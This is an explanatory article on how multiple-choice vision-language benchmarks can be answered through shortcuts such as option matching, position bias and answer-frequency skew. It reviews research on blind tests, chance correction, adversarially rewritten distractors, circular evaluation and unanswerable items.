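# Adversarial questions in multiple-choice vision benchmarks: how changed distractors and reworded tasks expose shortcut answering

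## How a model can pass a picture test without understanding the picture

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes images or video together with text and answers in text. Developers compare these models on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of questions with known answers, many of them multiple-choice. Many questions can be answered correctly using little or none of the picture, so a high score is often weaker evidence that the model understood the pictures than people usually assume. Here, an adversarial question is one that a test designer has written or altered to prevent such shortcuts.

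A multiple-choice item about a picture has four parts: the image, the question, the key (the option scored as correct) and the distractors (the wrong options). A shortcut is any way of reaching the key without the understanding the question is meant to test.

Benchmark makers like multiple-choice questions because grading is objective and easy to automate, as Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*. A free answer can be worded in dozens of ways, and somebody has to decide which of them count, whereas a program can grade a multiple-choice answer by comparing two letters. But providing options changes the task. The model only has to tell the right answer apart from a few wrong ones, which is usually easier than producing it.

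### One item, six shortcuts

In an invented example, a photograph shows a boy at a kitchen table with a lemon, a mug, a knife and a phone on it, and he is stretching his arm towards the lemon. The question is "What is the boy reaching for?" and the options are the four things on the table. This is a decent item because only the direction of his arm separates the correct answer from the distractors, but small changes would ruin it.

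Suppose the question becomes "Which fruit is the boy about to squeeze over his fish?", with lemon, banana, apple and melon as options. A model can now answer from world knowledge, without the picture. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) found such questions in popular benchmarks, including "What is the capital of Nebraska?", and suggested asking for the capital of the highlighted area instead. The flaw has persisted, and in *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) discuss an item whose map highlights Wyoming even though the question already names the state.

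A question can also contain its own answer. A real example from the 2024 paper is "What is the shape of the round dirt circle?"

Skewed answer frequencies are harder to spot because no single item looks wrong. If all the questions about what someone is reaching for come from one cooking programme, and the correct answer is "lemon" 60% of the time, a model that always answers "lemon" scores 60% on them. The position of the correct answer can be skewed too. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) reports that Gemma4-31B scored 100% with the images removed on a five-option task with a fixed layout, where guessing would score 20%.

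If the original question came with the options lemon, hammer, screwdriver and wrench, a model could pick lemon as the odd one out without seeing the image or the question. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, found Gemini 2.5 Pro doing this on a text-only science question about where to demonstrate an exothermic reaction. Shown only the options "car engine", "refrigerator", "frying pan" and "glass bottle", it chose the correct answer, the engine, as the one thing that does not belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with "gas stove" as the correct answer, the model chose the glass bottle. An option can also stand out by its form. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MedQA-MM*, took 306 medical image questions whose correct answer was noticeably longer or more specific than the distractors and edited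 them to remove that cue. Accuracy fell by 6.58 percentage points.

A fifth version offers lemon, passport, tennis racket and garden hose. No option is an obvious outlier, but only the lemon is in the photograph. Unlike the other five shortcuts, this one requires the picture. A model that picks the option that best matches the image will choose the lemon without reading the question or working out what the arm is doing.

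The last shortcut is memory. Test makers publish their questions on the web, where developers collect training data, so a model may recall an answer it has already seen. This is hard to prove. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* compared vision-language models, run without images, with the language models they were built on. Yi-VL-34B scored 68.6% on the school-science benchmark ScienceQA, 15.0 points above its language model, and the paper treats such gaps as a sign that test questions leaked into the visual training data. But the same language model reached 67.9% when the prompt included two worked examples, so in this case most of the gap seems to come from practice with the answer format.

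### Shortcuts that combine the question and the picture

The obvious precaution is a blind test, which runs the benchmark without its images to see what a model can still answer. A question that a model cannot answer blind may still be flawed, as *Beyond Question-Based Biases* (Dancette, Cadène and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates with VQA v2, a large set of questions about photographs. VQA v2 uses free-text answers, but the same mechanism applies to multiple-choice questions.

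Their method reduces each training example to a bag of tokens containing the words of the question, the names of the objects a detector found in the image, and the answer. A mining algorithm then finds recurring combinations, and the researchers kept a combination as a rule if it predicted the right answer at least 30% of the time. One rule predicts "tennis" when the question contains "what" and "sport" and the image contains a racket. It was right on 98% of the 667 training examples it matched and did slightly better on held-out ones. It fails on "What sport field is in the background?" when someone holds a racket in front of a soccer pitch. Roughly 90% of the some 1.12 million rules combined words and objects, while about 50,000 used only words and about 77,000 used only objects.

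To test whether models used such rules, Dancette and colleagues collected 63,298 validation questions on which every applicable rule gives a wrong answer. The accuracy of UpDown, a standard model of the time, fell from 63.5% overall to 33.9% on this subset, and the accuracy of the stronger ViLBERT fell from 67.8% to 39.2%. These drops somewhat overstate how much the models relied on the rules. The subset excludes the easy questions by construction and contains fewer of the common answers, so a model that relied on no shortcuts might also do worse on it.

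The behaviour on single rules is better evidence. One rule answers "skateboarding" whenever the question contains "what", "this" and "sport" and the image contains a skateboard. It applied to 31 validation questions and was wrong on four of them. UpDown and ViLBERT gave the rule's answer on all 31, including those four. A model that saw only the questions never gave that answer, and mostly answered "baseball". A blind test would therefore correctly show that these questions need the image, but a skateboard detector would be enough to answer most of them.

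Similarly, some items in recent benchmarks that ask a model to combine several images can be answered with one image or none. *ASTERISM* (2026) audited 32,688 items from 19 public benchmarks and found that 3.0% can be answered from the question alone and another 21.2% with only one of the images. A check that only tested items without any images would have caught about one in eight of these shortcut items.

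### What partial-input checks can show

A blind test is one of several partial-input checks, in which a tester withholds part of each item and measures how accurately the model still answers. Wang and colleagues compared the main ones on six sets of medical image questions. Averaged over 13 configurations of open models, accuracy was 62.63% on full items, 53.96% without the image, 43.84% without the question, and 29.71% with the options alone.

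A high score without the image shows that the text is often enough to answer the questions. It does not show whether the model relied on world knowledge, memory or poorly written distractors, and it cannot detect image matching. The score also depends on the prompt. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.1 on the same questions without images under two prompts. The model was less accurate when told that the image was missing and asked for its best guess than when given the question as though an image came with it. In the second case, it tended to describe a nonexistent image and reason from that description. Benchmark makers who screen questions with the first prompt will therefore miss some that can be guessed without the image.

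Removing the question exposes items that a model can answer by choosing the option that best fits the picture. Removing both the image and the question leaves only the options, and a high score then points to clues such as an odd one out, a telltale length or an answer that is correct unusually often. The fair baseline for this options-only score is the score from always giving the most frequent answer, which can exceed random guessing. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) uses this baseline. Training can also raise the options-only score. When Chandak and colleagues gave a small language model only the options from MMLU-Pro, a text-only exam benchmark, it scored 23%. After they trained it on options from the same benchmark, it scored 41% on items left out of the training.

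Answering correctly from the options alone is not always a defect, though. Balepur and colleagues found that GPT-5 could answer 55.7% of the grade-school science items in ARC this way, and they read the written reasoning of three other models to see how. Some of it was shallow, but much of it consisted of recalling facts, ruling out false statements or inferring the missing question. When a model guessed the question on ARC, its guess matched the real one 83% of the time if it then picked the correct answer, and 9% of the time if it picked a distractor. The researchers caution that written reasoning is only weak evidence of how a model chose its answer. Still, reconstructing a question from four options takes some knowledge of the subject.

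The opposite inference, that a benchmark is clean because a model given only part of the input scores low, is even less reliable. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) give a counterexample in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*. In their task, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They added one code word to each sentence. A with B meant "follows", A with F meant "contradicts", and A with D meant "neither". They arranged the remaining pairs so that every code word occurred equally often with each answer. A model that sees only one sentence therefore learns nothing about the answer, but a model that sees both can get it from the code words alone. They found a milder form of this problem in real data. A classifier that saw only the second sentence scored 70.1%, and adding the last noun of the first sentence,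 which gives a human reader almost no useful information, raised the score to 74.6%.

The checks also give little information about individual items. Zhang and colleagues had people label 3,000 items from three benchmarks by whether they could be answered from the image alone, the text alone, either one alone, or only both together. Labels inferred from the models' successes and failures under each condition matched the human labels for 41.5% of items, compared with 25% for random labelling. A more elaborate statistical method reached 61.3%.

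### Correcting for guessing

Raw accuracies also hide how much a model would earn by picking at random. This is the chance level: 1/k for an item with k options, averaged over the items if k varies. The chance-corrected score puts guessing at 0 and a perfect result at 1:

chance-corrected score = (accuracy − chance level) / (1 − chance level)

Chandak and colleagues' options-only results show why scores should be corrected for chance. Their trained model scored 39% on MMLU, which has four options per item, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, which has ten. After correction for chance levels of 25% and 10%, the scores are 0.19 and 0.34. The additional distractors in MMLU-Pro, which GPT-4 Turbo wrote, lowered the chance of guessing correctly but apparently made the correct answer easier to pick out.

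Blind tests need the same care. Asadi and colleagues report that four leading models of late 2025 kept 70–80% of their accuracy, on average, when the images were gone. That is a raw ratio, and guessing inflates it. Blind retention takes chance out of both halves:

blind retention = (blind accuracy − chance level) / (accuracy with the image − chance level)

In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) computed both figures for one small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The results below are for three of the multiple-choice benchmarks they used: BLINK (visual perception tasks), MathVerse (mathematics problems with diagrams) and MMVP (two options per item).

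| Benchmark | With image | Blind | Chance level | Raw ratio | Blind retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLINK | 0.493 | 0.409 | 0.377 | 0.83 | 0.27 |
| MathVerse | 0.465 | 0.394 | 0.260 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| MMVP | 0.660 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.76 | 0.00 |

BLINK and MathVerse have similar raw ratios of blind score to score with the image, but they differ once chance is subtracted. Many BLINK items have few options, so its chance level is high. The model scores only about 3 points above chance on BLINK without the image, compared with nearly 12 with it. On MathVerse, the model keeps about 13 of its 20 points above chance without the image. MMVP is the extreme case, because guessing accounts for its entire blind score even though its raw ratio looks respectable.

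The correction has limitations. The 95% interval for BLINK, 0.09 to 0.45, is wide but does not overlap MathVerse's 0.57 to 0.74. A stronger model could give different values for both. When a model barely beats chance with the image, the denominator approaches zero and the figure becomes meaningless. In the same audit, the figure for InternVL3-9B was −2.44 on one set of questions. Retention is also a ratio of totals, so 0.66 does not mean that two thirds of the items are faulty.

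### Five families of adversarial change

Benchmark designers can make five main kinds of change to prevent shortcut answering, and the example of the boy and the lemon can illustrate all of them. For example, designers can write new distractors, replacing the passport and the garden hose with the mug and the knife that are actually on the table. They can also move the correct answer, the lemon, through each position in the list, or delete it and see whether the model still chooses one of the remaining three options.

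Another approach links questions and gives credit only if the model answers all of them correctly. For example, a second photograph shows the same boy reaching for the knife, so a model that always answers "lemon" gets one of the two questions right and earns no credit for the pair. Group accuracy is the share of linked sets in which every answer is correct.

In adversarial filtering, designers run a model on each item and remove or rewrite the ones that it answers by a shortcut. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) argues for filtering with a text-only model trained on the benchmark's own questions, since such a model can find patterns that an untrained one misses.

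Finally, they can withhold the options and ask for an answer in free text. The model then can't pick an option because it stands out or because of its length, but it can still use world knowledge and memory just as effectively. Chandak and colleagues have a second model check the free-text answer against the key. This brings back the grading problem that multiple choice was meant to avoid, such as whether to accept "a piece of fruit" when the key says "lemon".

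## Visual7W, NExT-QA and MMStar: distractors that fit the image as well as the right answer does

Visual7W has 139,868 four-option questions about 47,300 photographs. The people who wrote its distractors saw the question and the correct answer but not the photograph. For "What animal is running?" they might offer tiger, lion and cat. All three suit the question, but they are easy to rule out if the photograph shows a dog in a park.

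Chao, Hu and Sha (2017), in *Being Negative but Constructively*, measured how much this gives away. They trained a small neural network to score each option, then trained further versions with part of each item withheld. The network scored 65.7% with the full item, and a version trained without the question scored only 3.3 points less, at 62.4%. A version trained on only the options scored 52.9%, more than twice the 25% expected from guessing.

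People who took the same tests scored 88.4% with the image, question and answer choices, and 75.3% without the question, so they too can often find the right answer by matching the choices to the image. Without the image, they scored only 36.4%, well below the network's 58.2%, probably because the network had first been trained on tens of thousands of answered questions and they had not.

Those answered questions contain a frequency skew. Each distinct correct answer in the training set serves as the key 3.6 times on average. If the distractors came evenly from the same pool of answers, each would also appear as a distractor about 10.7 times, but the actual average is 7.2. Chao and colleagues turned this into a rule that gives every option a score:

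score = times seen as key / (times seen as key + times seen as distractor / 3)

An answer with the average counts scores 0.6, an option that has only been a distractor scores 0, and an option that never appeared in training scores 0.5. Picking the highest-scoring option answers 48.73% of the test items correctly without using the image, the question or a neural network.

### Two kinds of distractor

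Chao and colleagues concluded that distractors should be plausible given the question alone, plausible given the image alone, and drawn from answers that are equally likely to be correct elsewhere. A single distractor can rarely meet the first two requirements, because an answer that fits both the question and the image is usually correct. If the question is "What vehicle is pictured?" and the photograph shows a train, the only such answer is "train". The researchers therefore gave each item three distractors that fit the question and three that fit the image.

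Their program finds distractors that suit the question by taking the correct answers to the most similar questions in the dataset. To measure similarity, it represents each question as the average of its word vectors, lists of numbers that are close together for words used in similar contexts. For distractors that suit the image, it takes the correct answers to other questions about the same photograph. In the example of the boy and the lemon, these might be "in the kitchen" or "four". Because both methods reuse correct answers as distractors, they also reduce the frequency skew.

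A filter then removes candidates that mean the same as the key. It deletes any candidate that contains the key or appears within it, such as "during the daytime" when the key is "daytime". It also deletes candidates whose meaning is too close to the key's in WordNet, a database that arranges word senses in a tree.

The researchers retrained the network on each new set of distractors, so it could learn any new quirks in that set. Its accuracy on Visual7W, in percent, was as follows.

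| Input | Original distractors | Three that suit the image | Three that suit the question | Three of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options only | 52.9 | 27.0 | 34.1 | 17.7 |
| Image and options | 62.4 | 27.3 | 55.0 | 23.6 |
| Question and options | 58.2 | 84.1 | 40.7 | 37.8 |
| Everything | 65.7 | 84.1 | 57.6 | 52.0 |
| Humans, everything | 88.4 | – | – | 84.1 |
| Chance level | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 14.3 |

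The middle columns show why one kind of distractor is not enough. When all the distractors suit the image, a model without the question scores close to chance, but a model without the image does as well as one that has it. The question alone can rule out answers such as "In the kitchen" when it asks what a boy is reaching for. When all the distractors suit the question, a model can still score 55.0% by matching answers to the image alone. With the mixture, the full model beats the best partial-input version by 14.2 points, up from 3.3.

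The mixed items have seven options, so raw accuracy falls partly because guessing succeeds less often. After correction for chance, the full model's accuracy falls from 0.54 to 0.44 and human accuracy from 0.85 to 0.81. The model that doesn't see the question falls much further, from 0.50 to 0.11. The model that doesn't see the image falls from 0.44 to 0.27, which is still well above chance, so the distractors that suit the question are not quite as plausible as the correct answer.

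In a control experiment, Chao and colleagues found that balancing answer frequencies does little to stop models from matching options to the image. They kept the original four options and added six correct answers from other questions, drawn at random according to how often they occur. The score of a model given only the options dropped to 11.6%, nearly the 10% chance level, but a model given the image and options without the question still scored 40.3%. When the six added options were the designed distractors instead, the model with the image and options scored 22.2%.

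The method helps less with yes/no questions, because the only sensible distractor for "yes" is "no". These questions make up 45,478 of the 121,512 validation questions in VQA, the other main dataset the team revised. With them excluded, access to the image raised the model's score by 15.5 points on the new items and 9.8 on the old ones.

### When the distractors are whole sentences

Answers reused as distractors can introduce new cues, especially when the options are long. In *Dataset Bias Mitigation in Multiple-Choice Visual Question Answering and Beyond*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found two such cues in VCR, a benchmark whose commonsense questions about complex scenes each have four sentence-long options.

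They call the first one unbalanced matching, which means that the key shares more wording with the question, or mentions more of the objects in the image, than the distractors do. The researchers counted shared runs of up to three words, using a list of object labels to represent the image. In 66.29% of items the key had more matches with the question than any distractor, while in 29.16% some distractor had more than the key. Matches with the image were almost balanced, with the key ahead in 42.75% of items and a distractor ahead in 40.23%. A program that picks the option with the most words from the question therefore scores about 66%, and VL-BERT, a trained vision-language model, scored 75.51%.

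The second is distractor similarity, where the distractors resemble each other more than they resemble the correct answer, so the correct answer is the odd one out. The average similarity was 0.36 among distractors and 0.31 between distractors and the correct answer. Even with this small gap, a text model trained on the options alone reached 51.84% accuracy, twice the chance level.

Both cues come partly from adversarial matching, the automatic procedure that supplied VCR's distractors. It gives each candidate answer from another question a weight:

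weight = log(relevance to the question) + λ × log(1 − similarity to the key)

The procedure then assigns answers to questions to maximize the total weight. The second term, whose influence depends on λ, is meant to exclude answers that are also correct. Wang and colleagues argue that dataset makers give this term so much influence that it also excludes good distractors. The procedure also does not use the image, so many distractors mention things that are not in the scene.

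Their replacement, adversarial data synthesis, starts by adding the image to the relevance term. CLIP, a model that measures how well a text fits a picture, compares each candidate with every object region in the image, and the best match counts towards relevance. ChatGPT then rewrites the top candidates, using a prompt that includes a caption, the main objects, the phrases the correct answer shares with the question and image, and five examples polished by human annotators. The annotators followed four criteria: a distractor should have about as many matches as the correct answer, contain nothing out of place in the scene, differ from the other distractors and be incorrect.

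A second component edits the images by erasing objects and filling the gaps with realistic background. If the erased objects are irrelevant to the question, the original answer is still correct; otherwise, the edited image serves as a counterexample in training.

To test models, the researchers selected about 2,700 VCR items on which partial-input models did badly and word matches were fairly even. They used the synthetic answers and images to expand these to about 11,000 items, and crowd workers checked every item. The word-matching program fell from 66.29% on the original benchmark to 43.93% on the expanded set. VL-BERT fell only from 75.51% to 70.46%, and UNITER, a similar model, from 76.72% to 72.48%.

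The trained models were evidently doing more than counting shared words. But the test is less demanding than it sounds, because only two of the four kinds of synthetic item contain new distractors, while the other two change only the image or the key.

### The same shortcut in newer benchmarks

Eight years after the Visual7W study, models could still often choose the right answer by matching the options to the image. Zhang, Li and Fernando (2025), in *Mitigating Easy Option Bias in Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, tested five small open models on three image benchmarks (MMStar, RealWorldQA and SEED-Bench) and three video benchmarks (NExT-QA, STAR and Video-MME). Average accuracy was 61.11% on complete items and 51.57% with the question removed. MMStar's makers had already filtered out items that language models could answer without the image, but such a filter cannot detect a shortcut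 that uses the image. Some MMStar items may also still be answerable without the image. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) found that three models did exactly as well without it on 303 of the benchmark's 1,500 items, although coincidence would account for many of those.

Zhang, Li and Fernando suspected that the correct answer usually fits the picture better than the distractors do. To check, they used CLIP to compare the image, or an average of the video frames, with each option and picked the closest match. CLIP never saw the question and cannot reason about one, but it still chose the correct answer 42.1% of the time, compared with the 20% to 25% expected from guessing among four or five options. So matching explains a good part of the result, though not necessarily all. The vision-language models scored about nine points higher than CLIP, and some of that gap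 could come from inferring the missing question.

The paper also reports that around 80% or more of the questions in five of the benchmarks suffer from this "easy-options bias", but it counts a question as biased if any one of the five models picks the right answer without seeing the question. Five models guessing independently would meet that criterion on 67% of five-option items and 76% of four-option items, so MMStar's 78.60% is only slightly above the guessing rate. The share of questions that all five models answer correctly is better evidence. On NExT-QA it was 27.17%, compared with 0.03% expected from five independent guessers.

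The researchers then built a generator of harder distractors called GroundAttack. It keeps the image, the question and the key, and replaces the distractors in three steps:

1. A vision-language model describes the image, or eight frames of the video, in detail.
2. A language model reads the description, the question and the key, and writes 128 wrong answers. The prompt says that each must be true of the video but must not answer the question.
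3. A program sorts the 128 candidates into four groups by meaning and takes from each group the one that best matches the image, according to a CLIP-style model.

Generating the candidates for NExT-QA and MMStar cost $8.75. The table gives percent accuracy with and without the question, for the strongest and weakest models on the rewritten NExT-QA items and for the average of all five models.

| Items | Qwen2.5VL-7B, with / without | DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny, with / without | Average, with / without |
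|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA, original | 79.6 / 62.3 | 59.6 / 52.1 | 71.1 / 57.3 |
| NExT-QA, rewritten | 50.4 / 25.6 | 25.8 / 18.4 | 42.5 / 26.1 |
| MMStar, original | 62.5 / 40.0 | 49.3 / 42.5 | 52.6 / 42.3 |
| MMStar, rewritten | 51.8 / 33.1 | 30.6 / 21.7 | 41.6 / 28.7 |

Chance on the rewritten items is 20%, so image matching now scores only a little above chance on NExT-QA and somewhat further above it on MMStar. But accuracy on complete NExT-QA items also fell by almost 29 points, and seeing the question raises accuracy by 16 points, only slightly more than the 14 before. We would expect these results if the models had been answering many of these items by matching, but also if the new items were much harder or some had two correct answers.

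Much of the difficulty comes from the third step. When the researchers chose four of the 128 candidates at random, Qwen2.5VL-7B scored 65.6% on NExT-QA, about halfway between its original and final scores. On MMStar it scored 63.3%, slightly better than with the original distractors.

Choosing the best match out of dozens of candidates could also make the distractors fit the image better than the right answer does. A model could then raise its score by picking the option that fits worst. DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny's score of 18.4% without the question, just below chance, weakly suggests this. Training a model on the rewritten options, as Chao and colleagues did with theirs, would be a stronger check.

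### Hiding the question in 2026

Some benchmark makers now check for this shortcut while they write the items. Kołos, Statkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Jako Tako or Fluent?*, did this for PoVisLE, a benchmark of 2,366 questions about Polish culture and language, 855 of them multiple-choice. They gave models the image and options without the question and reviewed any item the models got right more than about 60% of the time. Annotators then wrote more plausible distractors, added options or turned the item into an open question.

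Models could still answer many of the finished multiple-choice items without seeing the question. Six strong model configurations scored between 45.26% and 65.94% with the full input, and between 39.50% and 55.99% without the question. GPT-5.4 fell from 62.52% to 47.74%, and Claude Sonnet 5 from 61.28% to 53.03%. Guessing can't explain these scores, because a model gets credit only if it picks the correct answer in every rotation of the options, and random answers earn 0.38%. Removing the image lowered scores far more, with GPT-5.4 falling to 23.95%.

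Kołos and colleagues conclude that models cannot solve the benchmark from "answer-option artefacts alone". That holds for the benchmark as a whole, since accuracy without the question is zero on open questions and near chance on yes/no questions, but the conclusion does not extend to the multiple-choice part.

*MedQA-MM*, by contrast, reports that hiding the question hurt models' performance more than hiding the image. So a benchmark can pass one of these checks and do badly on the other.

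In *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?*, Zhang and colleagues (again a different team) ran the same test on people. They kept only items that most annotators could answer when shown the image, question and options together. They then showed five annotators the image and options, and five others the question and options. If at least three of the five in a group chose the correct answer, what that group had seen counted as sufficient. One SEED-Bench item asks what shoes a man is wearing and offers black leather boots, brown dress shoes, white sneakers and blue flip-flops. Anyone who sees the man's boots can answer without the question. Another item asks for the colour of the chair next to a blue couch. The room contains several colours, so the image and options are not enough without the question. The question and options are not enough either.

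As with options-only answers, a correct answer without the question does not always indicate a defect. The ScienceQA map of Wyoming comes with four state capitals as options, from which a reader can infer the question but not the answer. The annotators also agreed less when the question was missing than on full items (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.56 against 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement), so whether an image is judged "sufficient" depends partly on the annotator.

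### Can a matching distractor be correct by accident?

As distractors get better, the risk grows that one of them is also a correct answer. A distractor that fits the image describes something that is really there, so it is already partly right.

The Visual7W filter let some of these through. It rejects candidates whose WordNet similarity to the key is 0.9 or more, but "lady" and "woman" score only 0.632, while "cat" and "dog" score 0.857. A cut-off low enough to catch "lady" would also reject "dog" as a distractor for "cat". Other failures come from vague questions. If a photograph shows both sky and mountains, either is a correct answer to "What is in the background?"

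Judging by human scores, faulty distractors were probably a minor problem in the rewritten Visual7W and VQA items. Chao and colleagues had three crowd workers answer each of 1,000 such items per dataset. On Visual7W, human accuracy fell by 4.3 points, which the researchers attributed mainly to the larger number of options. On VQA, it was 89.0%, about the same as the 88.5% reported for the original.

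GroundAttack has no such check. Zhang and colleagues inspected its distractors by hand but ran no human study. The language model that writes them is given only a description of the picture, and the selection step favours the candidates that fit the picture best. Even the example in the prompt is doubtful. The question is what a white dog does after going to the cushion, and the correct answer is "Smell the black dog". One of the sample distractors, "Walk towards the black dog", is probably also correct, since the white dog would go over to the black dog to smell it.

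The results on MMStar's coarse-perception items, which ask about the picture as a whole, are another reason to suspect the rewritten distractors. Qwen2.5VL-7B originally scored 72.4% on these items with the question and 64.8% without it. After the rewrite it scored 40.8% and 34.4%. Accuracy fell sharply, but having the question helped no more than before, and three of the other models show the same pattern. If a question amounts to "what does this picture show?", an option that is true of the picture may be a second correct answer. Until people have answered the rewritten items, we can't tell how much of the drop comes from model errors and how much from errors in the answer key.

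## MMBench: rotating the options and taking the right answer away

Writing better distractors is slow, and any new distractor may turn out to be a correct answer. Test designers can instead keep the existing distractors and either reorder the options or remove the correct answer.

### Rotating the options

*MMBench* (Liu, Duan and colleagues, 2023) introduced a scoring rule called circular evaluation. The benchmark has 3,217 questions about images, each with two to four options, and a model must answer each question as many times as it has options. For the boy at the kitchen table, the first list might be lemon, mug, knife, phone. In the second query, the lemon moves to the end and the other options move up one place. This repeats until the lemon has been in all four positions. The model earns credit only if it picks the lemon every time. The program can stop at the first mistake, so most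 models need fewer than four queries per question.

A model that picks a letter at random in each query gets all four rotations right with probability (1/4)⁴ = 1/256, or about 0.4%, compared with 25% on a single query. A model that always answers A is right in exactly one rotation of each item, so it scores 0. But a model that always picks the option least like the others makes the same choice in every rotation. If that choice is right for a quarter of the items, the model still scores 25%. So circular evaluation almost eliminates the points gained from luck and position preferences, but not those gained from shortcuts based on the content of the options.

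All 21 models that Liu and colleagues tested scored lower under the new rule, by between 4.7 and 34.1 points. Some of that is just the loss of lucky guesses. To estimate how much, suppose a model knows the answer to a share k of the four-option items and guesses afresh on the rest:

single-query score = k + (1 − k)/4

circular score = k + (1 − k)/256

The last column below shows the circular score that guessing alone would produce, using the k derived from the single-query score. All figures are percentages.

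| Model | Single query | Circular | Circular, if only guessing were lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM-XComposer2 | 83.8 | 79.1 | 78.5 |
| GPT-4v | 85.1 | 74.3 | 80.2 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 73.7 | 62.5 | 65.1 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 61.4 | 37.4 | 48.7 |
| OpenFlamingo v2 | 36.7 | 2.6 | 15.9 |

The loss of lucky guesses explains the whole drop for InternLM-XComposer2 and most of it for LLaVA-v1.5-7B. GPT-4v lost about six points more than lucky guesses can explain, so some of its correct answers depended on the order of the options. OpenFlamingo v2 ended up close to zero, as a model with a strong preference for one position would. The predictions are slightly too high because some items have only two or three options and are easier to guess.

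Refusals also lower scores more under this rule, because one refusal fails the whole item. GPT-4v refused 1.8% of queries, mostly requests to name a celebrity. Liu and colleagues estimate that counting every refusal as correct would have raised its score on the test questions by 1.9 points.

### Searching for the worst order

Four options can be arranged in 24 orders, and rotation covers only four of them. In *Fool Your (Vision and) Language Model with Embarrassingly Simple Permutations*, Zong, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested the orders one by one until the model made a mistake, so a model gets credit for an item only if it answers correctly in all 24.

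They tested 13 open vision-language models. On MMBench, LLaVA-v1.5-13B dropped the least, by 13.9 points (from 72.3% to 58.4%), and the smaller LLaVA-v1.5-7B dropped the most, by 42.2 points (from 69.6% to 27.4%). The older LLaVA-7B fell from 52.9% to 0.1% on A-OKVQA, a set of commonsense questions about photographs.

Half of the 52 scores fell below what the paper calls random chance, which is 25% for a single answer with four options. Someone who guessed afresh in all 24 orders would almost never get an item right, so a score of 20% here is not worse than guessing. The language model Llama2-7B did score worse than guessing on BoolQ, a text benchmark with two options and therefore only two orders. It scored 8.2%, while independent guessing would score 25%, so it must often have chosen the same position when the options swapped places.

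Zong and colleagues argue that position preferences cannot explain all of this. When they moved the correct answer to the same position in every MMLU question, Llama2-7B scored 60.0% with the answer at A and 30.7% with it at C, the model's worst position. In the worst-order test, the model scored only 6.2%. This comparison is inconclusive because a fixed preference for A does the most harm when the most tempting distractor is at A and the correct answer is elsewhere, and they did not search for that combination when they moved only the correct answer. Their stronger evidence comes from PriDe, a method that estimates a model's general preference for each letter and corrects for it. PriDe raised Llama2-7B's worst-order score only to 6.4%, so the model's preferences seem to change from question to question.

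A low worst-order score also doesn't mean the model lacks the knowledge. Llama2-70B scored 33.2% on MMLU in the worst order, but its most frequent answer across all orders was correct on 65.4% of the questions, slightly more than the 64.7% it scored in the original order. The worst-order score falls when a model's answers change with the order of the options, and training can make those answers more stable. Fine-tuning Llama2-7B on science questions from ARC raised its worst-order score from 8.0% to 15.0%. When the training data contained the same questions with their options in every order, the score reached 47.7%.

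### Deleting the key

However the options are ordered, one of them is still correct, and a model can find it by choosing the least bad one. Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unsolvable Problem Detection*, turned MMBench questions into three kinds of item that have no correct option:

- **Absent answer** (820 items): the key is missing. The boy still reaches for the lemon, but the options are mug, knife and phone.
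- **Incompatible answers** (919 items): the options come from another question, so the list might offer four countries.
- **Incompatible image** (356 items): the question and options stay the same, but the picture comes from another question and might show a beach.

The researchers first removed questions that GPT-4 could answer without the image. They then checked the altered questions by hand and dropped those that still had a defensible answer.

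A model passes one of these items if it gives a reply such as "none of the above" or "I cannot answer". When the correct option has been removed, naming it also counts. GPT-4o-mini classifies replies that a simple text match cannot. The tested model has to pass in every rotation of the options. The main score, dual accuracy, is a group accuracy over pairs, which gives credit only if the model also answers the ordinary version correctly, so a model that declines every question scores 0.

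The researchers used three prompts. One gave no hint that the model could decline to answer, another added an option such as "None of the above", and the third told the model what to reply if every option was wrong. The table gives all scores in percent. The ordinary scores are for the questions used to make the absent-answer items, and the rest are dual accuracies.

| Model | Ordinary | Absent answer, no hint | Absent answer, extra option | Absent answer, instruction | Incompatible answers, no hint | Incompatible image, no hint |
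|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.2 | 45.6 | 57.8 | 59.3 | 56.1 | 65.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.4 | 47.8 | 49.0 | 52.3 | 57.7 | 69.1 |
| InternVL2-40B | 91.1 | 43.5 | 55.9 | 67.9 | 45.0 | 42.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 88.7 | 32.2 | 49.0 | 58.5 | 46.1 | 71.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 86.0 | 4.5 | 29.4 | 25.9 | 5.5 | 2.5 |

Miyai and colleagues conclude that a model that picks an option on such an item does not truly understand the question, but this is too strong when the prompt gives no hint. A student who has to choose from a list will often pick the closest option, even while suspecting a misprint. The effect of the hints suggests that many models were doing something similar. For example, CogVLM2-19B went from 0.0% to 46.1% on absent-answer items once "None of the above" was an option.

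But hints did not close the gap. With the extra option available, GPT-4o still scored 25 points below its ordinary score, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B almost 40 points below. To test whether the models were misreading the image or failing to reject wrong options, the researchers put the correct answer in the prompt. For instance, they told the model that the answer was three and offered two, four, eight and "None of the above". GPT-4o correctly chose "None of the above" for most types of question, which suggests that its remaining errors came from misreading the image. LLaVA-OneVision-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B did badly even though they no longer needed the image, so their low scores are weak evidence about how well they read images.

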